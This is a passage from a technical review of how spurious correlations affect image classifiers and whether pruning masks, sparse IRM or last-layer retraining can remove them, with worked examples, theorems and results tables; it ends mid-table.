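Park and colleagues use a model in which the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The input has one core feature, which always equals y, and D spurious features. Each spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, independently of the others. These features could represent the colours of D separate patches of ground. In the training data p is above 0.5, and in an unbiased test set it is exactly 0.5.

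The core feature is always right, so a classifier needs no other. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why training still puts weight on the spurious features. The sum of the D spurious features, multiplied by the label, has an average of D(2p − 1) and a standard deviation of 2√(Dp(1 − p)), which grows only with the square root of D. With 1,000 features that each match the label 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 31, so the sum has the wrong sign in fewer than one example in a billion. Together, the spurious features separate cows from camels almost as reliably as the core feature does, and by a wider margin.

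The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. When the data allow a perfect separation, gradient descent, the standard training method, slowly moves a linear classifier towards the widest margin. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the widest-margin classifier satisfies

‖w_sp‖ / w_core ≥ c√D / 2

where ‖w_sp‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared spurious weights, and c is a number smaller than 2p − 1. With c = 0.8 and 400 spurious features, the spurious weights are together at least eight times as large as the core weight.

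The result requires the number of features, D, to be large, but the paper's condition on D is too weak. For c = 0.8, 1,000 training examples and 99% confidence, the condition allows D = 3. If each feature matches the label about 90% of the time, at least two of the three disagree with the label in nearly 3% of examples, so they cannot separate the data. The mistake is an extra division by √D in one term of the proof. After correcting this, the same argument requires about 144 features, and the conclusion still holds.

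Even a single spurious feature can do harm. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier that uses only core features needs larger weights to separate more training examples. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the spurious feature for the many bias-aligned examples and the core features for the few others. Training time has a separate effect. Gradient descent gives the spurious feature some weight in its first steps, when every example contributes about equally, and the feature's share of the output then shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied bias-aligned images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying doesn't move the widest-margin boundary, yet networks trained on the copied data relied more on the spurious feature.

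The case for pruning is clearest when there are many spurious features. Zhang and colleagues state informally that, with enough of them, a sparse classifier matches a regular one on data like the training data and beats it when the spurious correlation no longer holds. They assume that the core features contain all the information about the label. They credit the benefit to "sparsity on proper places". The places matter because a sparse classifier can also keep the wrong features.

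### A worked example

Suppose training produces a core weight of 1 and ten spurious weights of 0.6. If k of the ten spurious features agree with the label, the total in favour of the right answer is 1 + 0.6k − 0.6(10 − k) = 1.2k − 5, which is negative when k is 4 or less. The table compares three masks on these frozen weights. The loss is the average of ln(1 + e^(−total)), the cross-entropy that mask searches usually minimise. A total of zero counts as half an error.

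| Mask | Training error (p = 0.9) | Test error (p = 0.5) | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.015% | 37.7% | 0.007 | 0.62 |
| Drop the core weight | 0.09% | 50% | 0.018 | 1.04 |
| Drop the ten spurious weights | 0% | 0% | 0.313 | 0.31 |

The masks differ little in training error, with about 1.5, 9 and 0 mistakes expected per 10,000 training images. Their training losses differ more, but the best mask, which keeps only the core weight, has the highest loss. It gives a total of 1 on every image, while keeping all the weights gives an average total of 5.8, and cross-entropy falls as the total rises. A search that minimises this loss on biased data, with no pressure towards sparsity, will therefore keep every weight. On balanced data, the mask that keeps only the core weight has the lowest loss.

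Gradual pruning has another problem. Removing the spurious weights two at a time raises training error from 0.015% to 0.04%, 0.13%, 0.37% and 1.0%, and the error drops to zero only when the last pair is removed. A procedure that stops when training accuracy falls would stop long before it reached the robust subnetwork.

### The bounds of Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues turned this comparison into two theorems. Their mask is random. It keeps the core weight with probability π_core and spurious weight i with probability πᵢ. The weights stay frozen after pretraining, and αᵢ is the ratio of spurious weight i to the core weight, which is 0.6 in the example. Theorem 1 bounds the error rate from above:

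training error ≤ 2 exp( −2 (π_core + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (4 Σ αᵢ² + 1) )

test error ≤ 2 exp( −2 π_core² / (4 Σ αᵢ² + 1) )

Park, Lee and colleagues give the proof in their appendix. The classifier errs when its total falls below zero. They calculate the average total, then use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent, bounded terms strays far from its average, to limit the chance of an error. The squared bracket contains the average total, and the denominator reflects how much the total can vary. In training, the spurious weights raise the average by (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ. At test time 2p − 1 is zero, so they add nothing. Keeping spurious weights therefore lowers the training bound and leaves the test bound unchanged.

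Theorem 2 adds bias-conflicting data. If a share φ of the spurious values is made to disagree with the label and the rest are left unchanged, the factor 2p − 1 in the training bound becomes 2p(1 − φ) − 1. This factor reaches zero at φ = 1 − 1/(2p), where each spurious feature matches the label half the time and the two bounds are equal. That share is 44% for p = 0.9 and 49.7% for p = 0.995. Park and colleagues' search follows from this result, since it oversamples images that are probably bias-conflicting.

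The theorems compare upper bounds, which can be far above the true error. In the worked example, with every weight kept, the training bound is 2.5% and the true error is 0.015%. The test bound is 176%, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 100%. It drops below 100% only if the squared ratios sum to less than about 0.47. For ten equal spurious weights, that means a ratio below 0.22.

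A more serious problem is that the test bound does not contain πᵢ. Removing all ten spurious weights cuts the true test error from 37.7% to zero, but the bound stays at 1.76 because its denominator still counts the removed weights. Theorem 1 alone therefore supports only the narrower point that biased training data favor masks that keep spurious weights, not that pruning those weights lowers test error. For a fixed mask, the bound is easy to fix by counting only the remaining weights in the denominator. Removing the ten spurious weights would then lower it from 1.76 to 0.27.

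The ratios αᵢ depend on how long the classifier trains. Park and colleagues prove, for a simplified loss and continuous training, that each spurious weight levels off at ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), about 1.1 for p = 0.9, while the core weight grows without limit. With unlimited time, the ratios would fall to zero and the dense classifier would become robust without pruning. But the core weight grows only logarithmically, so with ten spurious features and p = 0.9, it takes nearly ten million units of training time to outweigh all ten together, where a unit is roughly one step at a learning rate of 1. In a simulation with 15 spurious features and 500 passes through the data, the average ratio rose to about 1 as p approached 1. The spurious weights were then about as large as the core weight on average, so magnitude pruning could not pick them out.

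### A limit on the number of features

Instead of balancing the data, one can limit how many features the classifier may use. If the mask in the worked example could keep only one weight, the core weight would be the best choice even on biased data, with a loss of 0.313 and no errors. A single spurious weight would give a loss of 0.498 and misclassify 10% of training images. The weak features are powerful only when the classifier combines many of them, which a tight limit prevents.

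When three weights can be kept, however, the lowest training loss comes from keeping the core weight and two spurious ones, and the test error is 25%. When only one weight can be kept, the core feature's advantage becomes very small if the correlation is strong. If p is 0.99 and the spurious weights are as large as the core weight, the loss is 0.313 for the core feature and 0.323 for a spurious one.

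Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that if the true rule depends on at most k of n features, and the learner considers only rules that do the same, then with enough training examples any such rule that fits them all will also be accurate on new data. This requires the features used by the true rule or the learned rule to have the same joint distribution in the new data as in the training data, but all other features may change arbitrarily. The number of examples needed grows with k log n, so adding many irrelevant features requires few extra examples.

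The proviso covers the features in the learned rule as well as those in the true one. If the learned rule uses grass colour and that colour changes, the guarantee no longer applies. Sparsity limits the agreement needed to at most 2k features, but the learner may still pick unstable ones.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrated the idea with 2024 US census data. They trained a linear classifier on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using a penalty that drives weights to zero, and tested it on Texans. Balanced accuracy, which weights high and low earners equally, was 81.7% in Texas with 8 of the 711 input columns, peaked at 86.8% with about 101, and fell to 77.3% with about 702. Accuracy on held-out Californians was 87.5% with 101 columns and 87.6% with 702, so the drop in Texas would not have shown up in a test on Californians. The denser models used columns whose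 distributions differed more between the two states. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association because they compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns their joint distribution.

### IRM when features outnumber examples

IRM, which looks for one classifier that is optimal in every training environment, also fails when there are too many features. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model with two environments of n₁ and n₂ examples. The label is now a number that depends on d_core core features plus noise. Each of d_s spurious features is the label plus noise whose strength differs between environments, and d_r random features have no relation to the label. A selector Φ, a list of zeros and ones, chooses which features to use. L̂(Φ) is the lowest value of IRM's objective, the error plus the penalty, that the chosen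 features allow. IRM identifies the core features only if the core-only selector has a lower L̂ than every other selector.

Their Proposition 1 states that if d_core + d_s + d_r > n₁ + n₂, then L̂ = 0 for the selector that keeps every feature. With more weights than examples, a linear model can fit every label exactly, so the error is zero in both environments. The penalty is also zero because no other weights could do better in either environment. The core-only selector cannot achieve a lower loss, and label noise normally makes its loss higher. The result holds regardless of how the environments differ.

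Corollary 1 covers a worse case, in which the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples (d_s + d_r > n₁ + n₂). A selector that discards every core feature then also reaches zero. With 100 photographs from each of two countries, 201 irrelevant measurements would be enough.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that pruning after training may be too late, because a mask cannot restore core features that the trained network has stopped using. They are criticising modular risk minimisation, Zhang and colleagues' method, which trains the dense network before searching for a mask. Zhou and colleagues' own method, Sparse IRM, lets the mask keep at most K weights throughout training. Each weight has a probability of being kept, and these probabilities can sum to at most K. Each training step draws a random mask, updates the weights and probabilities together, then adjusts the probabilities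 so that their sum is within the limit.

Their Theorem 1, for the linear model, sets K to the number of core features and gives both environments n examples. If n > Q₁ + Q₂ ln(d/δ), where d is the total number of features, then with probability at least 1 − δ the core-only selector has the lowest objective of all selectors within the budget. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles ln d, but Q₂ grows at least as fast as the square of the number of core features.

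The proof considers two kinds of wrong selector. A selector that includes a spurious feature incurs the penalty, because the best weight for that feature differs between environments. A selector that replaces a core feature with a random one predicts the label less accurately. With enough examples, either effect exceeds the sampling error. The budget reduces the number of possible selectors from 2ᵈ to at most about 2dᴷ, so the condition depends on d only through its logarithm.

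The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The selected features stay within a fixed bound after rescaling, and extreme label noise is rare.
- Every core feature varies enough, and has a large enough weight, to explain a noticeable part of the label.
- The noise in every spurious feature differs between the environments by at least a fixed amount.
- Every spurious feature has a relation to the label that its best weight cannot hide.
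- The budget equals the number of core features, and the strength of the IRM penalty is set to suit constants that one would not know in practice.

### Results against model width

Zhou and colleagues tested Sparse IRM on two-class Colored MNIST, using fully connected networks of different widths (neurons per hidden layer). Colour is misleading in the test set, and a classifier that relies on the digit can reach only about 75% accuracy because some labels are wrong. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

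| Method | 50,000 images, width 64 | Width 160 | Width 640 | 20,000 images, width 64 | Width 160 | Width 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.9 | 20.2 | 22.6 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| ERM with a budget | 15.0 | 20.2 | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| IRM | 59.8 | 68.5 | 60.2 | 55.6 | 62.4 | 36.8 |
| IRM with modular risk minimisation | 62.0 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 53.6 |
| Sparse IRM | 63.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 64.7 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
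| ERM on data without the spurious feature | 72.6 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 71.6 |

IRM improved up to a width of 160 and then declined, more sharply with fewer images, which is consistent with Proposition 1. Sparse IRM kept improving. REx, a different penalty that equalises the loss across environments, gave a similar pattern. Sparse IRM's gain over IRM was also large for a ResNet-18 on Colored Object, a set of objects on coloured backgrounds, where Sparse IRM reached 87.4%, IRM 72.5% and modular risk minimisation 58.4%.

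Sparsity alone did very little. Adding the sparsity budget to ERM raised accuracy by less than one point at a width of 640, and from 51.6% to 54.4% on Colored Object. Gains were large only when the budget was combined with a penalty that uses the environments.

The budget in these experiments is also much looser than the one in the theorem. A network of width 640 has about 661,000 weights, and the published algorithm keeps half of them. That leaves more than six weights for every training image, so the subnetwork is still large enough to memorise the data. The dense network of width 64 has only about 29,000 weights, and IRM reached 59.8% with it. Zhou and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to K, which suggests that the theorem's mechanism, in which the budget leaves no room for spurious features, does not fully explain the results.

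They also tested directly whether colour information had survived by training a small new network to predict an image's colour from the internal representation of each width-640 network, on images where colour and label were unrelated. This new network was right 89.2% of the time for IRM, 83.4% for modular risk minimisation and 50.0%, or chance, for Sparse IRM. This is stronger evidence than test accuracy that a subnetwork does not use a spurious feature, but it comes from one kind of network on one simple dataset.

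### Assumptions that real networks break

Park and colleagues assume that the core feature always equals the label, while Zhou and colleagues assume that it predicts the label with some noise. This difference affects whether IRM can work. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) consider one core feature that determines the label and one spurious feature. Any classifier whose core weight is positive and larger than the absolute value of its spurious weight makes no errors in the training environments. But only classifiers with a spurious weight of zero are sure to make no errors when the spurious feature can change arbitrarily. If the loss counts only errors, all these classifiers satisfy IRM's condition, and adding training environments does not narrow the choice.

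Ahuja and colleagues prove that limiting the information in the representation, known as an information bottleneck, can repair this failure, and a budget on features might do the same. Their guarantee requires the core features at test time to stay within the range of values seen in training, because otherwise no algorithm can guarantee success at classification. They also point out that the usual Colored MNIST suits IRM because some of its labels are wrong. On a version in which the digit fully determined the label, IRM did no better than ERM. In most datasets labelled by people, the object determines the label, so Sparse IRM's gains on Colored MNIST may not carry over to them.

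The linear model of Park and colleagues also makes the spurious features independent of one another, but patches of grass in one photograph are usually all green. Suppose the ten spurious features in the worked example always agreed with each other and the weights stayed the same. Keeping every weight would then misclassify 10% of the training images and give a training loss of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the core weight alone. Minimizing the loss on biased data would still not select the core weight alone, because keeping three spurious weights with it gives a lower loss, 0.17, even though that combination gets half of an unbiased test set wrong. Keeping every weight gives a low training loss in the original example because the errors of many separate cues cancel out, so whether the same happens in practice depends on how far a real background behaves like many separate cues.

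Zhou and colleagues restrict their theory to linear models because IRM's guarantees concern the best possible solution, and little is known about the best solutions of deep networks. A linear model also gives each feature its own weight, whereas a network mixes its inputs in the first layer. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space rather than a few columns, but the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to n instead of log n.

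Masks face a further problem when neurons mix features. Suppose one neuron computes the core feature plus the spurious feature, another computes the core minus the spurious, and the output adds the two neurons. The spurious parts cancel, so the dense network relies only on the core feature. If a mask removes the second neuron, the output becomes core plus spurious, which is zero whenever the two disagree. Removing the first neuron instead gives zero whenever they agree. Pruning either neuron therefore makes the output depend on the spurious feature. None of these theorems covers how often training produces such networks.

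## Searches guided by unbiased data

Only experiments can show whether a trained network keeps its core and spurious features separate enough for a mask to split them. The most favourable experiment searches for the mask using images in which the spurious correlation is broken. If the search still fails, biased data are not the reason. If it succeeds, the network contains a robust subnetwork, but anyone who has such images could also train on them directly, so the subnetwork should be compared with the result of that training.

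### A digit classifier inside a colour classifier

Zhang and colleagues built FullColoredMNIST, a ten-class set of coloured digits. They trained a dense network on images in which colour correlated with digit, and the network came to rely on colour. They then ran the Gumbel-sigmoid search of Csordás and colleagues on images distributed like the test set, where that correlation no longer holds. The search found the "digit module" they were looking for. Zhang and colleagues wrote that models that focus on a spurious correlation still contain "unbiased functional subnetworks".

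Zhang and colleagues study networks trained with ERM, IRM, REx and Group DRO. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, lowers the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Zhang and colleagues note that penalties like REx's work well only if they are introduced around step 100 of training. They connect this to the view that such methods mainly select among features the network has already learned, as a mask does.

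The experiment shows that a mask can turn a colour-reliant network into a good digit classifier. But because the search fitted the gates to labelled, unbiased images, it may have created that classifier rather than found it already in the network. A useful control would be to run the same search on a network that has not yet learned the digits.

### Modular risk minimisation

Zhang and colleagues then turned to retraining and proposed the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, that some subnetwork outperforms the dense network once the correlation is broken. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*, add the condition that the subnetwork trains from scratch for the same number of iterations as the dense network. A subnetwork can outperform the dense network and still be poor, because a dense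 network trained on biased data may do very badly on unbiased data.

Modular risk minimisation trains the full network, searches for a mask, and retrains the surviving weights from their original starting values. These steps do not require a particular training objective, so the method can be combined with IRM, REx and Group DRO to give ModIRM, ModREx and ModDRO. An "oracle" version gives the mask search extra information about the test data. It estimates how much a good mask could help if finding one were not a problem, but it could not be used on a new task.

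Wang and colleagues compared these combinations on FullColoredMNIST, ColoredObject and SceneObject, which places photographed objects in real scenes instead of on plain colours. There were two training environments, in which 80% and 60% of the images had the background assigned to their class (90% and 70% for SceneObject). The remaining training images and all the test images had random backgrounds. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, without and with the mask.

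| Training objective | FullColoredMNIST | with mask | ColoredObject | with mask | SceneObject | with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2 | 81.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| IRM | 78.0 | 89.3 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| REx | 87.8 | 92.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Group DRO | 62.9 | 80.5 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| Training on unbiased images | 94.0 | – | 75.8 | – | 45.5 | – |

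On the digits, adding a mask to ERM closed 59% of the gap to a network trained on unbiased images. It closed 9% on ColoredObject and slightly lowered accuracy on SceneObject. Wang and colleagues don't report the spread across runs, so differences of a point or less may be noise. They also promote a rival pruning method, which gives them a reason to stress this one's weaknesses. Still, with all four objectives, the gains were large only on the simplest dataset.

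Wang and colleagues object that the search needs data from outside the training distribution, which is rarely available. This objection applies fully to the oracle and the digit-module experiment. It applies less to the basic method, which can take its mask from any available dataset, though a biased dataset may yield a biased mask. Their own benchmark was also fairly mild. If the two environments were the same size, about 27% of the digit training images were bias-conflicting, compared with 1% or less in the harder benchmarks.

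### Frozen weights and a second head

In *Debiasing surgeon*, Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024) introduce a method called Finding Fantastic Weights. It does not retrain the network or otherwise change its weights, so their results apply to the trained network itself.

They split the trained network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which predicts the label from those features. They then attach a second head to the encoder, the same size as the classifier, and train it to predict the spurious feature, such as colour, without changing the encoder. If a head of this size can predict the colour from the encoder's features, the classifier could use the colour too.

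The gates minimise an objective with two parts:

J = L(y, ŷ) + γ I(b, b̂)

L is the ordinary classification loss, with y the label and ŷ the prediction. I is the mutual information between the true spurious feature b and the head's guess b̂, which measures how much b̂ reveals about b. The number γ sets the balance between the two, and Nahon and colleagues use 10. Making the head guess wrongly would not be enough, because a head that always answers "red" for green and "green" for red still reveals the colour completely.

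Each weight wᵢ has a gate score mᵢ. The weight keeps its full value if the score is positive, and the search multiplies it by 2σ(mᵢ/τ) if the score is negative, where the temperature τ starts at 1 and halves at each stage. A weight with a score of −0.1 keeps 95% of its value at τ = 1, 62% at τ = 1/8 and 0.3% at τ = 1/64, so weights with negative scores gradually fade out. At each stage the search trains the head and the gates until performance on validation images stops improving. The search ends when the faded network performs the same as one with the negative-score weights deleted.

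The structured version applies the same rule to the outputs of whole neurons. Nahon and colleagues placed gates throughout the encoder because they judged that masking only its final features would probably fail, since the spurious information may be spread over many of them. The objective does not reward sparsity, so the method removes a weight only if doing so improves the classification or hides the spurious feature.

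### Results by strength of the correlation

Nahon and colleagues' first test used Biased MNIST, a set of digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained the dense network on 60,000 biased images and the gates on 36,000 separate images in which colour and digit were unrelated. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images, in per cent. Guessing would give 10%.

| Bias-aligned share of the dense network's training images | 99% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
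|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 88.5 | 74.2 | 46.0 | 10.0 |
| Unstructured mask | 97.8 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 22.3 |
| Structured mask | 97.6 | 96.7 | 92.5 | 19.9 |
| Best competing method | 98.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Head predicting colour, dense network | 98.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Head predicting colour, unstructured mask | 15.7 | 17.1 | 27.8 | 23.1 |

In the first two columns, deleting a little under half of the weights raised accuracy to about 97%, and the head could barely predict the colour. The choice of weights mattered more than their number. When Nahon and colleagues instead removed the smallest 50% of weights, the head still predicted the colour with 99% accuracy, and at 90% sparsity its accuracy was 98%.

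The last column is the most relevant to where the digit classifier comes from. At 99.9%, the dense network was trained on only about 60 bias-conflicting images and the gates on about 32,000. The search still could not assemble a digit classifier from the network's weights. Nahon and colleagues explain that the dense network had too few bias-conflicting images to learn the digits properly. The competing method, which trains all the weights with a contrastive loss (one that pulls related examples together in feature space), reached 94%.

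A second experiment adds the control that the digit module lacked. Nahon and colleagues stopped the dense network's training early on the 99% version. After half an epoch or less, the masked network was at chance. After one epoch it scored 13.5%, and after ten it scored 46.4%, though this last figure varied widely between runs. The dense network itself scored only 16.7% at ten epochs, so it had learned something about the digits that its own output hardly used. The gates therefore seem to depend on features learned in ordinary training, at least in this small network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a failed search does not prove that no mask exists.

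Corrupted CIFAR-10 gave a less flattering comparison. Here uLA is a method by Tsirigotis and colleagues that uses no labels for the spurious feature.

| Bias-aligned share | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 20.5 | 23.9 | 29.9 | 43.0 |
| Structured mask | 52.0 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| uLA | 34.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 74.5 |

Nahon and colleagues describe their result as better than the state of the art, but a method with less information about the bias did better in the last three of the four columns. Their network, a ResNet-18, started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise objects there rather than from the biased images. The gates also trained on 6,000 balanced images, about 5,400 of them bias-conflicting, while the most skewed training set contained only about 250 bias-conflicting images. The masks removed only about 2% to 7% of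 the weights, so the subnetworks were very different from winning tickets. Most of the removed weights were in the first layers, where a network could detect image damage with simple filters.

On CelebA hair colour, the mask raised accuracy from 80.4% to 87.1%, and the head's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 72% to 50%, which is chance. The best competing method reached 91.4%. The structured version of the mask reached 87.0%, almost matching the unstructured one, even though its search chose among fewer than 5,000 channels in ResNet-18 instead of about 11 million weights.

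The abstract of *Debiasing surgeon* also states that the masked architecture is incapable of learning the bias. The experiments keep the weights frozen throughout, so they do not test this claim. Testing it would require retraining the masked network on biased images and checking whether it learned the colour bias again.

### When removing a spurious feature costs accuracy

Nahon and colleagues argue that a perfect mask can still lower accuracy. They write the error caused by losing the spurious feature as

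ε = K(1 − φ)

where φ is the model's reliance on the feature, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and K is the extent to which the task itself depends on the feature. Suppose a fifth of the pictures from a camera trap are so dark that only the background gives a clue to the animal. Then K is 0.2. A model that relies fully on the background makes no errors of this kind, one with φ = 0.5 gets 10% of the pictures wrong for this reason, and one that ignores the background gets 20% wrong.

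Relying on the background also causes errors, because the background is misleading on bias-conflicting images. Let ρ be the share of bias-aligned images. In the model of Nahon and colleagues, full reliance gives an accuracy of ρ and no reliance gives 1 − K. Ignoring the feature improves accuracy only if K is smaller than 1 − ρ. On data with ρ = 0.9 and K = 0.2, going from full reliance to none lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. On a balanced test set with ten classes, ρ is 0.1, and the same change raises accuracy from 10% to 80%. Whether to remove a spurious feature thus depends on the data on which the model will be used.

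Between these extremes the algebra is less reliable, because the paper's joint probabilities sum to one only when φ and K are both 0 or both 1. At ρ = 0.9, the sum can fall short of one by up to 0.1. The curves of performance against φ and K are therefore only a rough guide.

Nobody measures K in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues assume that the core features contain all the information about the label, which amounts to K = 0. Accuracy can drop after masking even when K should be zero, so a drop is not evidence that K is large. In Multi-Color MNIST, for example, the digit alone determines the label, but the colour of the left half of the background matches the digit in 99% of training images and the colour of the right half in 95%. The mask lowered unbiased accuracy from 58.9% to 36.4%. It raised accuracy from 7.7% to 35.9% on images where both colours conflicted with the digit, and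 accuracy became nearly equal across the four groups. The mask had removed most of the network's reliance on colour, but the network had not learned enough about the digits to classify them well without it.

### Spending the same images on the last layer

In most of these experiments, the mask search used thousands of unbiased images that the dense network it was compared with did not have. The obvious alternative is to retrain some of the weights on those images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) replaces only the final layer of a trained network, fitting the new one to a small set in which all groups are equally common. This method, called deep feature reweighting, has one setting to tune, the strength of a penalty that drives weights to zero and so makes the new layer drop some features altogether.

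The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are a spurious sign that the second sentence contradicts the first.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Whole network on a balanced subset | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
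| ERM with a new last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

A small set of balanced images can be enough to reach high worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a subset balanced across its four groups contains at most 224 images. Training a whole network on such a subset, starting from ImageNet weights, gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%. Fitting only the last layer to balanced images from the validation set gave a higher worst-group accuracy, but lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%.

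Kirichenko and colleagues also tested what the frozen features contain. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. In another test, they joined two images, an easy spurious one above a harder core one. Networks that scored 0% on the worst group still had features from which a new last layer could classify the core image. Retraining the last layer failed in the hardest case, where the spurious image predicted the label perfectly and the core image was a small photograph of a car or truck. As in Biased MNIST at 99.9%, the dense network had not learned the core features, so a later repair could not recover them.

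These results make the success of a mask search less surprising. If the core features are already available at the last layer, the output can be made to depend on them either by deleting the weights that carry the spurious features or by giving the core features larger weights in a new layer. The CelebA results don't show that the mask works better. The 87.1% that Nahon and colleagues report for the masked network is probably unbiased accuracy, because their dense network's 80.4% is close to the unbiased accuracy of ordinary training on this task. Deep feature reweighting scored 88.3% on its worst group, so its average over the groups is at least that high. The comparison is indirect, because deep feature reweighting used a larger network, ResNet-50, and a different set of balanced images.

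None of these papers compares the methods on equal data. A fair test would start with one biased network and one set of balanced images, and use the images to learn a mask, fit a new last layer, fine-tune all the weights, and train a fresh network from scratch. If the new last layer did as well as the mask, the experiment would show only that the core features were present, not that they formed a subnetwork. If the fresh network did as well, the gain would come from the balanced images and would reveal little about the biased network. A mask that clearly beat both would be much better evidence that the search had found something inside the encoder.

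Last-layer retraining has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet network that tends to classify by texture. When an image's shape and texture pointed to different classes, the network followed the shape 21% of the time. Training a new last layer on images without texture information raised this to 34%, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A mask that acts on earlier layers might remove a spurious feature more thoroughly, as the low accuracy of Nahon and colleagues' second head suggests.

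All these methods need balanced images, which are often unavailable. *Debiasing surgeon* uses an unbiased version of the dataset, which some of the team now call impractical in real settings. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) keeps the frozen weights and the second head but learns the mask from the biased training set alone.

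## Searches that use only biased training data

Most people who discover that a network relies on a spurious feature have only the training set that caused the problem. In the standard benchmarks, 95% to 99.5% of that set is bias-aligned. At 99.5%, a set of 60,000 coloured digits has only about 300 images whose colour usually goes with a different digit, so closing the gates for colour does little to reduce the average loss that a mask search minimises.

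In two experiments, masks learned from biased images did not improve accuracy. Park and colleagues ran modular risk minimisation on ten-class Colored MNIST at this ratio and learned the mask from the biased training images. Unbiased accuracy was 61.0%, slightly below the dense network's 62.4%. De Moura Matos and colleagues ran the search from *Debiasing surgeon* on a training set in which 99% of the digits had their usual background colour. The mask lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 80.6%, whereas the same search had exceeded 97% with balanced images. A search on biased data needs a substitute for balanced images.

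### Finding the bias-conflicting images

The method of Park and colleagues, Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), looks for the rare useful images inside the biased set. It begins by training a separate network that is meant to be as biased as possible. If p is the probability that this network gives to the correct label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q lies between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each image's effect on the weights by p^q. With q = 0.7, an image that the network already classifies with 90% confidence keeps 93% of its usual effect, and an image at 10% keeps only 20%. Early in training the easy images are the bias-aligned ones. The network therefore learns the spurious feature and largely ignores the images that contradict it. DCWP then treats every training image that this network gets wrong as bias-conflicting.

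On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images, DCWP's list included 75% of those images. Of its entries, 86% were correct and the other 14% were bias-aligned images. A simpler method, which makes the list with an ordinary network stopped early in training, found 80% of the bias-conflicting images, but only 20% of the images it listed were correct. Using this less accurate list lowered DCWP's final accuracy from 41.6% to 36.2%, still above the 28.0% of ordinary training.

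### Learning the mask and fine-tuning

The main dense network trains normally on the biased data, and its weights then stay frozen while the mask search runs with Gumbel-sigmoid gates. The search minimises

λ × (average loss on the listed images) + (average loss on all other images)

plus a sparsity penalty and an alignment loss. Because each group has its own average, the listed images count as much as all the others even at λ = 1. If they make up 0.5% of the set, each one has 199 times the influence of a bias-aligned image. In practice, DCWP draws the listed images more often instead of multiplying their loss. The oversampling applies Park and colleagues' second theorem.

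Oversampling a few images usually leads a large network to memorise them. Park and colleagues argue that a mask search is less prone to this, because the sparsity penalty limits how much of the network it can keep and because it draws a new random mask at every step.

The alignment loss acts on each image's representation, the list of numbers z that the network computes just before its final layer, scaled to length 1. For an image i and a partner j with the same label, it adds

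−log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over the other images in the comparison. This term is small when i lies closer to its partner than to the rest. DCWP pairs each cow on sand with all other cows, and each cow on grass only with cows on sand. It leaves out pairs of cows on grass, since pulling those together would strengthen a cluster that already shares a background.

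After the search, DCWP fine-tunes the surviving weights, starting from their trained values and using the same oversampling and alignment loss. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent, except in the BFFHQ row, which gives accuracy on bias-conflicting images only, where random guessing gives 50%. BFFHQ is a set of portraits in which age is the label and gender is the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Bias-conflicting share | ERM | Modular risk minimisation | Best rival without spurious labels | DCWP |
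|---|---|---|---|---|---|
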